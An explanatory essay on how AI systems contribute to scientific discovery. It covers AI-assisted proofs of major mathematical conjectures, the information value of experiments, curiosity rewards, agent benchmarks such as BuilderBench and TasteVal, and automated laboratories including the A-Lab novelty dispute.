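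The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, describes how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. It states that the zeros of a certain function, apart from a simple known family, all have a real part of exactly 1/2. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI's model showed that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8.

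On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which he had developed with an internal version of Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Lean experts certified it within a day, after confirming that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis. Others have since shortened it to 300,000 and even 76,000 lines, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*.

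In December, Anthropic posted a five-page solution to the invariant subspace problem, with Claude as the author. The problem is whether every well-behaved linear transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of the space into itself, as a rotation of ordinary space does with its axis. Claude's counterexample shows that the answer is no.

These results are strong evidence that a system trained on human text can go beyond what people know, at least where computation is enough. Mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis, so the new knowledge is the proof. But in May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs among a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* describes how finding the disproof meant going against the established opinion, so a model that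 had only learned to repeat what experts believe would have wrongly answered that the conjecture was true.

### Pretraining, reinforcement learning or search

OpenAI published summaries of some of the model's reasoning, estimates of computing power and the number of problems it had attempted. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI withheld the prompts and the computing power for each problem. These disclosures don't cover how much of the training was RL, which problems the model practised on or what it could do before RL.

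OpenAI said in September that a model had resolved more than 100 open problems in less than a month of training, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. If the model was training on those problems, some of the proofs came from something like TTT-Discover. But the problems may have been used only to test it, since OpenAI's August announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, described using open problems to evaluate models during development.

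Search outside the model probably contributed little to most of the October results. AlphaEvolve and TTT-Discover go through many candidates for one problem, while OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's estimate that the ten solutions from August also cost little, about $2,000 in tokens in total, or $200 each, which is less than one run of TTT-Discover. The model seems to have searched within its own reasoning, and Mowshowitz notes that its reasoning traces show a lot of checking.

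That habit of trying an approach, checking it and starting again probably owes a lot to RL. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* points out that mathematical answers are right or wrong, which lets models learn from their mistakes. Five years ago, an OpenAI model scored 55% on a school maths test, while children aged nine to twelve scored 60%. Pretraining has also improved enormously since then, so we can't credit RL alone for the progress.

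The most famous results needed more than a prompt. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI spent millions of dollars' worth of computing power on the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of seven famous problems. It solved one of them, about the equations of fluid flow, in September. (An academic working on the same problem suggested that the model might have drawn on his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies.)

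Alpöge worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis for about six weeks. In a letter quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes choosing the plan, which was to combine two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, and finding the right place to apply them. After that, Claude "far outpaced" him. Some of the credit for the proof therefore belongs to Alpöge, who knew which direction to try.

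Researchers could better judge how much credit the base model deserves by giving it thousands of attempts at the same problems, as in the pass@k studies, and checking the results in Lean. Only OpenAI can currently do this. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that people should treat the claims about single prompts as unverified until others can use the model.

The ability doesn't seem to depend on one company's secret. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that, according to Alpöge, the public version of Claude Fable reproduced about half of OpenAI's August results within 24 hours, with a generic prompt and no internet access.

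### New concepts or new combinations

The disproof from May looks mostly like recombination. The model built its arrangement of points with tools from algebraic number theory that mathematicians had used for decades, but hardly anyone had thought to apply them to a problem about points in a plane. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* concludes that the disproof introduced no new techniques. This resembles Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's disease, except that the model also had to prove that the connection worked.

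The model moved to richer and richer number systems while keeping fixed the size of the piece it took from each. According to the mathematician Will Sawin, the natural approach is to take larger and larger pieces of one number system, which only leads back to Erdős's old bound. Sawin writes that it wasn't obvious to any human why the model's approach works. Thomas Bloom, another mathematician who examined the proof, credits the model's patience and its familiarity with a vast range of methods.

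Experts also found that later results recombined existing ideas. They told Scientific American that two of the most exciting August results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, finds many familiar ideas in OpenAI's partial result on the Riemann hypothesis. He describes them in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* as things people had toyed with but lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together.

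There is also evidence that AI systems' proofs can contain new ideas. Keating's first impression of the full Riemann proof was that it uses something completely different. Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said that the conjecture's proof introduces a completely new construction, as her husband Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse*. In November, a research system built on an Anthropic model proved another conjecture, about when quantum computers can be much faster than ordinary ones. Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026) reports that this proof builds on earlier work by three mathematicians but depends on a new inequality.

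Alpöge's account of the Riemann proof contains both. He calls the argument a descendant of one that Sergei Stepanov used for a related problem. Stepanov's method relies on multiplicity, the number of times a function hits zero at the same point, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Ideas from the simpler setting led Alpöge and Claude to imitate multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, known operations that had not been used this way before. Claude suggested how long the chain should be.

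Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner, said in March that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, which quotes him, the new proof is too long and rough for anyone to say yet what ideas it offers. A new connection looks more likely so far, because Tao has since said that the proof seems to draw on the full power of modern work in several advanced areas of number theory, according to Not Boring's *Weekly Dose of Optimism #221*.

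Some mathematicians think the proof lacks the most important thing, an explanation. In The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Maksym Radziwiłł says that mathematics is about asking "why?" and that this proof doesn't provide an answer. James Maynard, a Fields Medal winner, thinks it could rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people understand it.

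The models have clearly invented new constructions and new steps. A concept in Byrnes's sense also has to make many other facts easier to find. Lean can certify a proof in a day, but showing that a concept does this takes longer, and Lean can't score it. OpenAI says that the disproof from May has already inspired further work. Dwarkesh Patel's interview with the maker of the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, *Grant Sanderson*, includes the argument that it can take a century to find out whether a conceptual breakthrough was a good one.

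### When the checker is weak

Google Research's *AI as a research partner* argues that an AI system making mathematical discoveries needs either a proof that a computer can check or an expert to certify the result. Experts are slow and can be wrong. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions mathematicians had not yet published. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. The company at first thought that six of the model's solutions were probably right, but later concluded that one of them was wrong.

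By October, models had become much better at checking themselves. Roughly 400 of the 722 manuscripts had no Lean code, including the three that OpenAI withdrew the next day. Mowshowitz argues that the model's checking must be pretty good, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake. *Slopocalypse*, a blog post about the release, says that some of the proofs are wrong and that the papers are sloppy. If most of the papers without Lean code are correct, a model's own judgement can be a fairly reliable check in mathematics. That would also weaken Sutton's complaint that generative AI can't evaluate what it produces.

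A checker can also be exact but incomplete. The organisers of the graphics-processor contest found that TTT-Discover's winning program saved time by storing some numbers less precisely. The rules allowed this, but the organisers warned that it could cause numerical problems in full-scale use. The score that TTT-Discover optimised didn't cover every condition in which people might run the program.

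The gap is wider in most of science. Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, praised the August results but argued that cancer research lacks the right-or-wrong feedback and endless artificial practice that mathematics offers. A system could generate thousands of candidate cancer treatments, but no program can determine which would work in patients. Checking them would require either a simulator, whose mistakes the search would exploit, or a laboratory, which would allow far fewer attempts.

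Theoretical physics lies in between, because a computer can check a theory's mathematics but not whether the theory describes the world. Defector reports that an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens and failed to produce a realistic quantum theory of gravity. One failure doesn't show that a model can't produce one. But even if a model produced several consistent theories, physicists would need an experiment to choose between them.

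## Learning by choosing experiments

Two theories can fit everything anyone has observed equally well but predict different results from an intervention. Suppose X is whether a certain gene is active in a cell and Y is whether the cell divides. Each is 1 (yes) half the time and 0 (no) otherwise, and they have the same value in 90% of cells. X might cause Y, with Y taking X's value nine times out of ten, or Y might cause X in the same way. Either way, X and Y will both be 1 in 45% of cells, both be 0 in another 45%, and differ in the remaining 10%. Training a model to predict records of X and Y can't show which theory is right, because both theories give the same loss on any number of records.

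An experimenter can find out by switching the gene on, which sets X to 1. If X causes Y, Y will be 1 with probability 0.9. If Y causes X, switching the gene on does not affect Y, which will still be 1 with probability 0.5.

A hidden third variable could also cause both X and Y. In that case Y wouldn't respond to X either, so the experimenter would have to set Y as well and see whether X responds. The doctors in the fish-oil trial assigned the capsules at random because of the same problem. People who already take fish oil may also smoke less, so comparing them with everyone else would mix the effect of fish oil with the effect of smoking.

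### What one trial is worth

A single trial gives only weak evidence, as measured by its expected information gain (the expected drop in uncertainty). Suppose the experimenter first considers "X causes Y" and "Y causes X" equally likely, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. After they set X to 1, the chance that Y is 1 is 0.7, the average of 0.9 and 0.5.

If Y turns out to be 1, the probability that X causes Y rises to 0.45/0.7, or 64%, which leaves 0.94 bits of uncertainty. If Y turns out to be 0, the probability falls to 0.05/0.3, or 17%, which leaves 0.65 bits. The expected gain is therefore

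$$1 - (0.7 \times 0.94 + 0.3 \times 0.65) \approx 0.15 \text{ bits}$$

Watching X and Y without intervening provides no information. Setting both provides none either, since neither can then respond to the other. But the 0.15 bits add up over repeated trials, and after about a dozen, the right theory typically looks about a hundred times as likely as the wrong one.

The calculation covers only the theories on the experimenter's list, so the experimenter still has to think of the right one. If a hidden variable causes both X and Y and the experimenter hasn't thought of that, a dozen trials will probably convince them that Y causes X.

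### How many experiments a larger system needs

Three variables can already form 25 different causal structures, even without feedback loops. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, worked out how many experiments it takes to identify any structure of $N$ variables. If each experiment can randomise only one variable, the answer for three or more variables is $N-1$. If an experiment can randomise as many as the experimenter likes, the answer is only

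$$\lfloor \log_2 N \rfloor + 1$$

For 1,000 variables, that means 10 experiments instead of 999. In the worst case, no smaller number will do.

Fewer experiments are needed when each one tests many pairs of variables at once. To find out whether one variable affects another, an experiment has to randomise the first and leave the second alone. Suppose there are eight variables, numbered in binary from 000 to 111. Three experiments, one for each digit, randomise the variables that have a 1 in that position. Each experiment randomises exactly one variable in 16 of the 28 pairs. Any two of the numbers differ in at least one digit, so the three experiments together do this for every pair.

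All three experiments randomise variable 111, so the experimenter can't see whether any other variable affects it. They can find out by also observing all eight variables without intervening. Any variable that has a direct link to 111 but isn't affected by it must affect it. Passive observation is therefore still useful, although it can't determine the structure alone.

Eberhardt and colleagues assume that there are no hidden common causes, no feedback loops and no bias in which cases get recorded. They also count all the trials run under one set of conditions as one experiment, and it could take thousands to establish which variables depend on which. In practice, nobody can randomise 500 genes at will. With 64 variables, their formula gives 19 experiments if the experimenter can randomise at most eight at a time, compared with 7 if there is no limit and 63 if the limit is one.

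### When choosing the question helps

Choosing what to test can save just as much when the unknown is a single number. Suppose a material conducts electricity perfectly below some temperature but not above it, and a physicist wants to locate this threshold to within a thousandth of the range of possible temperatures. Testing at random temperatures would take about 1,000 tests, because only then are neighboring test temperatures typically that close together. If the physicist tests the midpoint of the remaining range each time, ten tests are enough, because ten halvings divide the range by 1,024.

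Random tests waste effort because the physicist could predict most of the results. Once the physicist has narrowed the threshold to a hundredth of the scale, 99% of random temperatures fall outside that range.

This advantage can disappear when success is rare. Suppose a drug works only within a range of doses that covers a thousandth of the scale and could be anywhere on it. A failed test rules out only the ranges that include the tested dose, so finding a dose that works may take about 1,000 tests, however cleverly the researcher chooses the doses. After that, they can find both ends of the range by halving. If the drug worked at half of all doses, a couple of tests would probably be enough to find one that works. So the value of choosing experiments depends on how wide the range is, which the researcher doesn't know in advance.

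Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has the same difficulty when a model always fails a problem. In such cases, a hint can replace hundreds of experiments. For example, someone who has read about a similar drug may already know a dose that works. This is a good reason to combine experiments with what a model has learned from text.

A learner that chooses its tests can end up less accurate than one that doesn't. If it always tests close to its current estimate of the boundary, it never checks the regions where it is already confident. In one standard example, the learner overlooks a whole group of cases and keeps an error rate of 5% however many tests it runs, although 2.5% was possible. Results near a boundary are also often the least reliable, and if a search halves the range after each test, a single wrong result can make it permanently discard the half that contains the boundary.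 Researchers can reduce these risks by choosing some tests at random and repeating the important ones.

### Rewarding curiosity

An agent in unfamiliar surroundings has no list of theories to compare, so it can't easily calculate expected information gain. Researchers have instead tried rewarding such agents for curiosity. The simplest version rewards the agent for its prediction errors, because a surprise often means there is something to learn.

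This goes wrong if the room contains a screen that shows a random digit every second. Even the best prediction gives each digit a probability of 1/10, so the agent's penalty stays at 3.3 bits per digit. Suppose the room also contains eight switches, each of which turns on a different lamp. At first the agent can't predict which lamp will light up, and the penalty is 3 bits. Once it has learned the wiring, the penalty and the reward are both zero. The agent will therefore watch the screen and never have a reason to leave. A scientist with the same reward might keep timing the decay of single radioactive atoms, because those times are also random.

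Writing expected information gain in another way shows what has gone wrong:

$$\text{gain}(\xi) = H(y \mid \xi) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(y \mid \theta, \xi)\big]$$

Here $\xi$ is the experiment, $y$ is its result and $\theta$ is the unknown that the experimenter cares about. The first term, $H(y \mid \xi)$, is how uncertain the result is beforehand, and the second is how uncertain it would still be to someone who knew $\theta$. For the gene experiment, these are 0.88 and 0.73 bits, so the gain is 0.15 bits, as before. For the screen, both are 3.3 bits, so the gain is zero. A reward for prediction error counts only the first term, so it rewards noise as well as information about $\theta$.

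A reward for learning progress avoids this by paying for the fall in the agent's average penalty $\bar L$ over time:

$$r = \bar L_{\text{earlier}} - \bar L_{\text{later}}$$

The agent gets no reward from the screen, because its predictions of it never improve. It gets reward from the switches only while it is learning to predict them, so it then moves on. Among the cellular automata that Finzi and colleagues tested, an agent with this reward would spend most of its time on rule 54, the one with a lot of structure to learn.

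Learning progress measures what an agent has recently learned, so an agent that uses it to choose experiments may give up on a problem that, like general relativity, needs a long period without progress before a breakthrough. The agent could also make steady progress on something useless, such as memorising a wallpaper pattern.

### Learning to experiment by reading

If some theories can be told apart only by intervening, a system that only predicts text might seem unable to learn about causes. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causality, has argued that a system fitted to observed data can learn only associations, whatever objective it optimises. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) give two replies in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*.

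Text records interventions as well as observations. A paper that reports "we switched the gene on, and 18 of 20 cells divided" describes an intervention, and the result is still causal evidence for someone who only reads about it. Human text contains a vast number of such reports, along with more ordinary ones, such as accounts of how somebody fixed a computer program.

The other reply is that a system can learn how to experiment by watching, and then run its own experiments. To test this, Lampinen and colleagues trained an agent to imitate an expert in a small artificial world with five variables, A to E. The causal structure changed in every episode. The expert first set each variable in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to make one variable as large as possible. In the training episodes, D never affected E.

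The researchers then gave the agent new structures in which, for the first time, the strongest influence on E ran through D. The agent experimented, found the effect and used it, earning close to the best possible reward. Its actions matched the optimal strategy better than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whatever had given E its highest value. In a version with ten variables and a cue that marked five of them as relevant, the agent also learned to experiment only on those five, even for combinations missing from its training.

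Experiments with Chinchilla, a 2022 language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text, gave a similar result. The model had to find out by experiment whether colour, shape or texture determined the reward. The four worked examples in its prompt covered only two of these features, and it could handle the third only when the examples included explanations and reasoning.

This counters the claim that passive training makes experimentation impossible, but experiments are still necessary. The agent had to intervene when it met a new structure, and a follow-up test confirmed that observing wasn't enough. So a model may learn from text how to find out whether X causes Y, but if nobody has ever intervened on X or Y, it will have to run the experiment or get someone else to run it.

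The worlds were also tiny, and the agent learned from an expert who always explored before trying to succeed. Published papers are less useful for learning to explore, because they rarely mention the hours researchers spent trying things to see what would happen. Lampinen and colleagues expect that systems with some active training will usually develop more robust strategies.

### The agent that wouldn't turn a block

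*BuilderBench* (Ghugare, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models experiment well when they get the chance. In its simulation, an agent controls a robot arm and has to stack cubes into 51 different structures. The agent receives the target position of each cube and can try again after failing. Tests from March 2026 used agents based on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

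Agents that had three episodes and kept notes from one to the next solved over 90% of the easy tasks, which only require putting each cube in its place. The best agent solved two of the 27 hard tasks, which require some kind of trick, and most agents solved none.

One of the hard tasks uses only three cubes. The agent must put one on the ground and two side by side on top, forming a T. The cubes are 4 centimetres wide, so the centre of each upper cube lies 2 centimetres from the middle of the base, exactly above the base's edge, and the cube topples. The agent can solve this by turning the base 45 degrees, so that its corners reach 2.8 centimetres from the middle, far enough to support both upper cubes.

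*AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* (Ghugare, Narasimhan and Eysenbach) describes how Opus 4.6 attempted this. It placed an upper cube on the base, and the cube slid off. The agent correctly noted that only half of the cube's width had been on the base. It then guessed that the two upper cubes would steady each other once both were in place, and planned to repeat the placement 2 millimetres lower or to start with the other cube. In the last episode, it held one upper cube in place with the gripper and concluded that two correct cubes out of three was the most anyone could achieve. In its final notes, it mentioned angling a block as a possible creative solution but called this unlikely.

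By that point, the agent could expect to learn almost nothing from trying the same placement again, because it had good reason to predict that the cube would fall. It would have learned much more by turning the base, which would have taken only a few seconds of simulated time.

Opus 4.6 made similar mistakes on other tasks. In one, the targets were two positions in mid-air, and the solution was to grip both cubes at once. Opus 4.6 instead guessed that an invisible base would hold the cubes up, although its first episode had already shown them resting on the ground. When it had to pack four cubes closely together, it assumed the problem was the robot's inaccurate grip and never checked. Ghugare and colleagues conclude that the agents nearly always did what they expected to solve the task immediately, and rarely acted just to learn.

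A lack of experiments may not have been the whole problem. Someone who thinks carefully about where the weight rests can solve the T without touching a cube, so the task tests imagination as much as experimentation. The agent planned badly, trying to put cubes where other cubes already stood. It also worked from lists of coordinates, while a person would look at the blocks.

Curiosity rewards didn't solve the problem either. Ghugare and colleagues also let simpler agents practise without being given a target. Some chose goals they had seldom reached, and others earned a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. The best learned to handle one cube and made some progress with two, but achieved almost nothing with three.

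Tests from the summer of 2026 found related weaknesses. In *CausalGame* (2026), 30 models played games with hidden causes, biased samples and faulty measurements. The best possible strategy survives about 82% of the time, and every frontier model fell well short of that. Even the agents that did well struggled to identify the hidden mechanism. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents working on two real research questions settled on unpromising approaches too quickly. They did so even though the researchers, who had seen the problem in trial runs, required them to spend a minimum amount of time exploring.

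Some of this may be habit rather than inability. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026) puts language models into a framework that makes them design and refine experiments and save what they learn as reusable skills. GPT-6 Astra failed the hardest of the paper's physics puzzles without the framework. With it, such models can reach nearly 100%, although their weights don't change.

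### Choosing experiments in AI research

By October 2026, a model was choosing experiments more efficiently than human experts in at least one field. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models and 24 experts eight open-ended problems from AI research. They keep the problems secret but published a similar, unused one. In it, the researcher selects 500 million tokens of training text from a nine-language pool about ten times as large, so that a small model trained on the selection predicts good text as well as possible.

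The expert or the model only describes each experiment. A separate coding agent, the same for everyone, writes the program, runs it on a single high-end graphics processor and reports the results. Each attempt gets 40 hours of processor time. Programming skill therefore hardly matters, and the test measures how well the expert or model designs experiments and draws conclusions from them.

The main score is the processor time the best expert needed to reach a result, divided by the processor time a model needed to reach an equally good one. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 on average, so it would need about 17 hours where the best expert needed 40. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mostly because there are only eight problems and the scores differ a lot between them. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

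Opus 5.5 reached the experts' level much sooner than they did, but its final result was only a little better than theirs. On a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the best expert's solution scores 1, it finished at 1.14.

Experts were still better at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest of them began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, which also scored above the experts overall, rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real. This is a serious fault in an experimenter, but it does less harm here because Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately kept the scoring noise low.

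They also tried forcing Opus 5.0, an earlier model, to keep thinking while it waited for results. It began to write down numerical predictions in advance and list conditions for stopping an experiment early. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, though this could be chance. Like the framework for physics puzzles, this suggests that models are capable of better experimental practice than they normally show.

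Jaffe and Sherburn found no truly new ideas in the models' experiments. They had a model search the literature for precedents to 540 of the final solutions and about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts. The better solutions mostly combined known methods, sometimes with a modification. The same was true of the human experts' solutions, which contained no invented components either. People and models may not be likely to invent much in forty hours on one processor.

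### Why the results differ

| | BuilderBench | TasteVal |
|---|---|---|
| Newest models tested | Early 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
| Feedback | Whether each cube is in place | A score on a continuous scale |
| Help from existing text | General physics, but little about this particular task | Many papers on similar problems, and web search |
| What usually works | Giving up an obvious approach | Improving a decent solution step by step |

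Part of the difference is the age of the models. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, which failed the block task, also did badly on TasteVal, scoring 0.40 and 0.28. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the best TasteVal score has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so a newer model such as Opus 5.5 might well turn the block.

Age can't explain everything, though. GPT-6 Astra scored 1.6 on TasteVal but failed the hardest physics puzzles without a framework that made it experiment.

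The feedback probably matters a lot. In TasteVal, a researcher can try a small change and keep it if the score rises, so a greedy agent can get a long way. With the three cubes, the same approach leads to holding one cube in the gripper, which puts two out of three in place. To do better, the agent has to disturb a base that already counts as correct, with no immediate reward.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested the role of feedback more directly by hiding the score on four of the problems. They told Opus 5.0 that a score existed but not how they calculated it, and showed it no results. Its efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop isn't statistically significant. The human experts also never had to work without a score, so they might have slowed down just as much.

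Most scientific questions are more like this version. Opus 5.0 usually built its own test from public data that it guessed would resemble the hidden test. This is sensible in AI research, where such data is easy to find and a computer can produce every experimental result. It wouldn't help with a disease or a material that nobody has measured.

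## Experiments in physical laboratories

To find out whether an amino acid protects yeast from a poison, someone has to grow yeast with both. An automated laboratory does this with robots and passes the results to a program, which uses them to choose the next experiment.

In 2009 Ross King and colleagues reported that a robot called Adam had, with little human help, proposed 20 hypotheses about which yeast genes produce certain enzymes and tested them by growing mutant strains. The results supported 12 hypotheses that had no earlier evidence. Six others already had strong evidence in the literature, but Adam's database did not include it.

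### From yeast records to a new experiment

King's group has since connected language models to Adam's successor, Eve. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that starts from about 60,000 recorded facts about baker's yeast. A program searches these facts for rules that pick out groups of mutants, such as those unusually sensitive to formic acid. Each mutant is missing one gene. The program then uses another laboratory's measurements of 4,678 mutants to check whether each group has unusually high or low levels of some amino acid.

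This produced 1,933 hypotheses. One was that extra glutamate makes yeast less resistant to formic acid. It was based on records in which the mutants that tolerated the acid poorly tended to contain more glutamate. Those records can't establish that glutamate is the cause, since a missing gene might both raise glutamate and weaken the cell. Testing the hypothesis therefore required adding glutamate to otherwise normal yeast.

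The program gave priority to the strongest associations and chose a control for each, which was an amino acid that shouldn't matter. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, drafted several plans, picked the best and turned it into instructions for the machines. Robots mixed the liquids, grew the yeast for 20 hours and prepared the cells for a mass spectrometer, which measured the substances inside them. The program then fitted a formula to the growth:

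$$\log G = \beta_0 + \beta_1 F + \beta_2 c + \beta_3\,F c$$

Here $G$ is the total growth, $F$ is 1 if the yeast got formic acid and 0 if it didn't, and $c$ is the amount of added glutamate. (The full version has another term for the control.) The coefficient $\beta_2$ is glutamate's effect on yeast without the acid, and $\beta_3$ is how much the acid changes that effect. The hypothesis predicted a negative $\beta_3$.

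The result was positive, so glutamate helped the poisoned yeast. But alanine, the control, helped much more and almost cancelled the acid's effect, so the benefit was not specific to glutamate.

The program then reanalysed the same data to find a better explanation. It fitted the growth of the acid-treated yeast to the levels of substances inside the cells and ranked the substances by their weight in the fit. The next experiment tested aminoadipate, the highest-ranked substance that the laboratory had in stock. Aminoadipate partly rescued the yeast, by about 7% for each millimole per litre.

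Brunnsåker and colleagues say nobody had shown this before, whereas earlier work had already linked glutamate to formic acid tolerance. But the new result is weak because aminoadipate is highly toxic to yeast. For example, if the acid alone leaves 20% of normal growth and aminoadipate alone leaves 40%, the two together should leave 8% if their effects are independent. If measured growth can't fall below 10%, the measurement will be 25% above the expected value, and the formula will count this as a rescue even though none happened. Brunnsåker and colleagues acknowledge that such saturation might have affected the result.

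They evaluated nine hypotheses, one of them with existing data. The mass spectrometer analysed 976 samples, 336 of them only for quality control. They ran new experiments on seven hypotheses that came from the old records. Two results matched the predictions (arginine makes caffeine more harmful to yeast, and glutamate does the same for spermine), three were the opposite of what was predicted, and two showed little effect. This looks no better than guessing, though seven is a small number.

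Ievgeniia Tiukova, one of the researchers, says in Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026) that people couldn't have worked from so much information. She may be right, but the information didn't make the predictions reliable. The experiments still taught biologists something when a prediction failed. For example, the records suggested that lysine would make yeast more sensitive to concentrated sugar, but it protected the yeast.

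People prepared the stock solutions and reference samples, moved some plates and files between machines, and checked every plan for safety. Brunnsåker and colleagues say the system needs no intellectual input beyond a definition of its scope and limits. That definition includes a lot of intellectual work, since people also built the database and chose what sort of hypothesis to test.

### What A-Lab made

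A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, mixes powders, heats them and examines the products with X-rays. Its builders announced it in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023). According to Chemistry World, they said it had attempted 58 new compounds in 17 days and made 41 of them. A few months later, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that none of the 41 was new.

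The dispute is about how to identify a powder. A crystal scatters X-rays at particular angles, so its diffraction pattern is a series of peaks. A program calculates the pattern that a candidate structure would produce and adjusts the candidate to fit the measured peaks. But different structures can produce nearly the same pattern.

A-Lab took its targets from a database of computed materials that contains only ordered crystals, in which each element has its own positions. In many real crystals, two elements share the same positions at random. Such a database can therefore list an ordered version of a familiar disordered material, which will look new.

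One of the targets was an oxide with three magnesium atoms for each nickel atom, Mg₃NiO₄. The ordered crystal should have a peak at about 21 degrees, and the measured pattern has none. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide also mix in any proportion, and the size of the crystal's repeating unit changes almost evenly from one to the other. If $x$ is the share of nickel, the size in ångströms is roughly

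$$a(x) = 4.214\,(1-x) + 4.172\,x$$

A-Lab's sample measured 4.203, which makes $x$ about 0.26, or one nickel atom to three magnesium atoms. This is the ratio expected if the two oxides had mixed in the proportions of the recipe. Chemists have studied such mixtures for many years. Another target, an oxide of lead, tin and antimony, was probably a variety of Naples yellow, a pigment used by the ancient Egyptians.

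Leeman and colleagues reviewed the 36 compounds that A-Lab's builders had classed as full successes. They found no evidence of the predicted order in 24 of them. The fit was too poor to rely on in 18 cases, the fitted structure wasn't the predicted one in eight, and three compounds were already in the standard database of known crystals. Many compounds had more than one of these problems. The critics worked from published graphs rather than the original data and didn't claim that their own fits were definitive.

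In 2026 Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published an *Author Correction*. They wrote that "new" had meant new to A-Lab's prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They also reanalysed the diffraction patterns by hand, and reviewers checked this work. The reanalysis confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and left four inconclusive. The team also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. The corrected paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, no longer has "novel" in its title and reports 36 successes out of 57.

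The two sides now disagree less than these numbers suggest. The corrected paper counts a target as made even if the product is partly disordered, and the disordered versions are mostly the ones the critics said were already known. So A-Lab probably made most of what its builders now say it made. That is a good result for a robot working with powders, but poor evidence that A-Lab can discover materials.

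The builders had tried to check for novelty by excluding compounds that appeared in the crystal database, in a handbook, or in a collection of recipes from over 24,000 publications. But a search for a formula can miss closely related compounds. For example, a search for Mg₃NiO₄ wouldn't find MgNiO₂, another mixture of the same two oxides, which was in the crystal database.

Leeman and colleagues recommend trying to explain the measurements with known materials before concluding that a material is new, and measuring its composition separately. These checks matter more as laboratories become more automated. A program that looks for materials missing from a database will tend to find omissions in the database rather than new materials, and faster robots will only produce more of these false discoveries. Adam had a mild form of the same problem.

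The problem has continued since the A-Lab dispute. *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions* (Juelsholt, 2025) describes it in MatterGen, a Microsoft model that proposes materials. To demonstrate MatterGen, researchers made one of its predicted compounds, an oxide of tantalum and chromium, which also turned out to be disordered.

### Ideas, settings and whole studies

"AI discovery" can mean that an AI system had an idea, tuned a procedure, or ran a whole study. Systems that only propose hypotheses leave the experiments to people. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025) reports that one such system, OriGene, proposed a new drug target for liver cancer and one for colorectal cancer, and that tests on patient-derived material supported both.

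Nature Asia describes two similar systems, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, whose developers published their results in *Nature* in 2026. Robin suggested that ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug, might treat a common cause of blindness, and in the laboratory the drug helped retinal cells clear away debris. According to Clinical Laboratory International, Elemento notes in a commentary that the validated hypotheses from both systems mostly recombine facts already in the literature. They resemble Swanson's idea about fish oil in this respect, and they still need clinical trials, as his did.

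Other systems choose settings within a fixed procedure. Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف* describes PoLARIS, which makes tiny lead-free crystals in flowing droplets and measures how brightly they glow. Scientists chose the starting materials and the goal, and PoLARIS varied the proportions, temperature and reaction time. It improved the brightness over 120 experiments in 12 hours.

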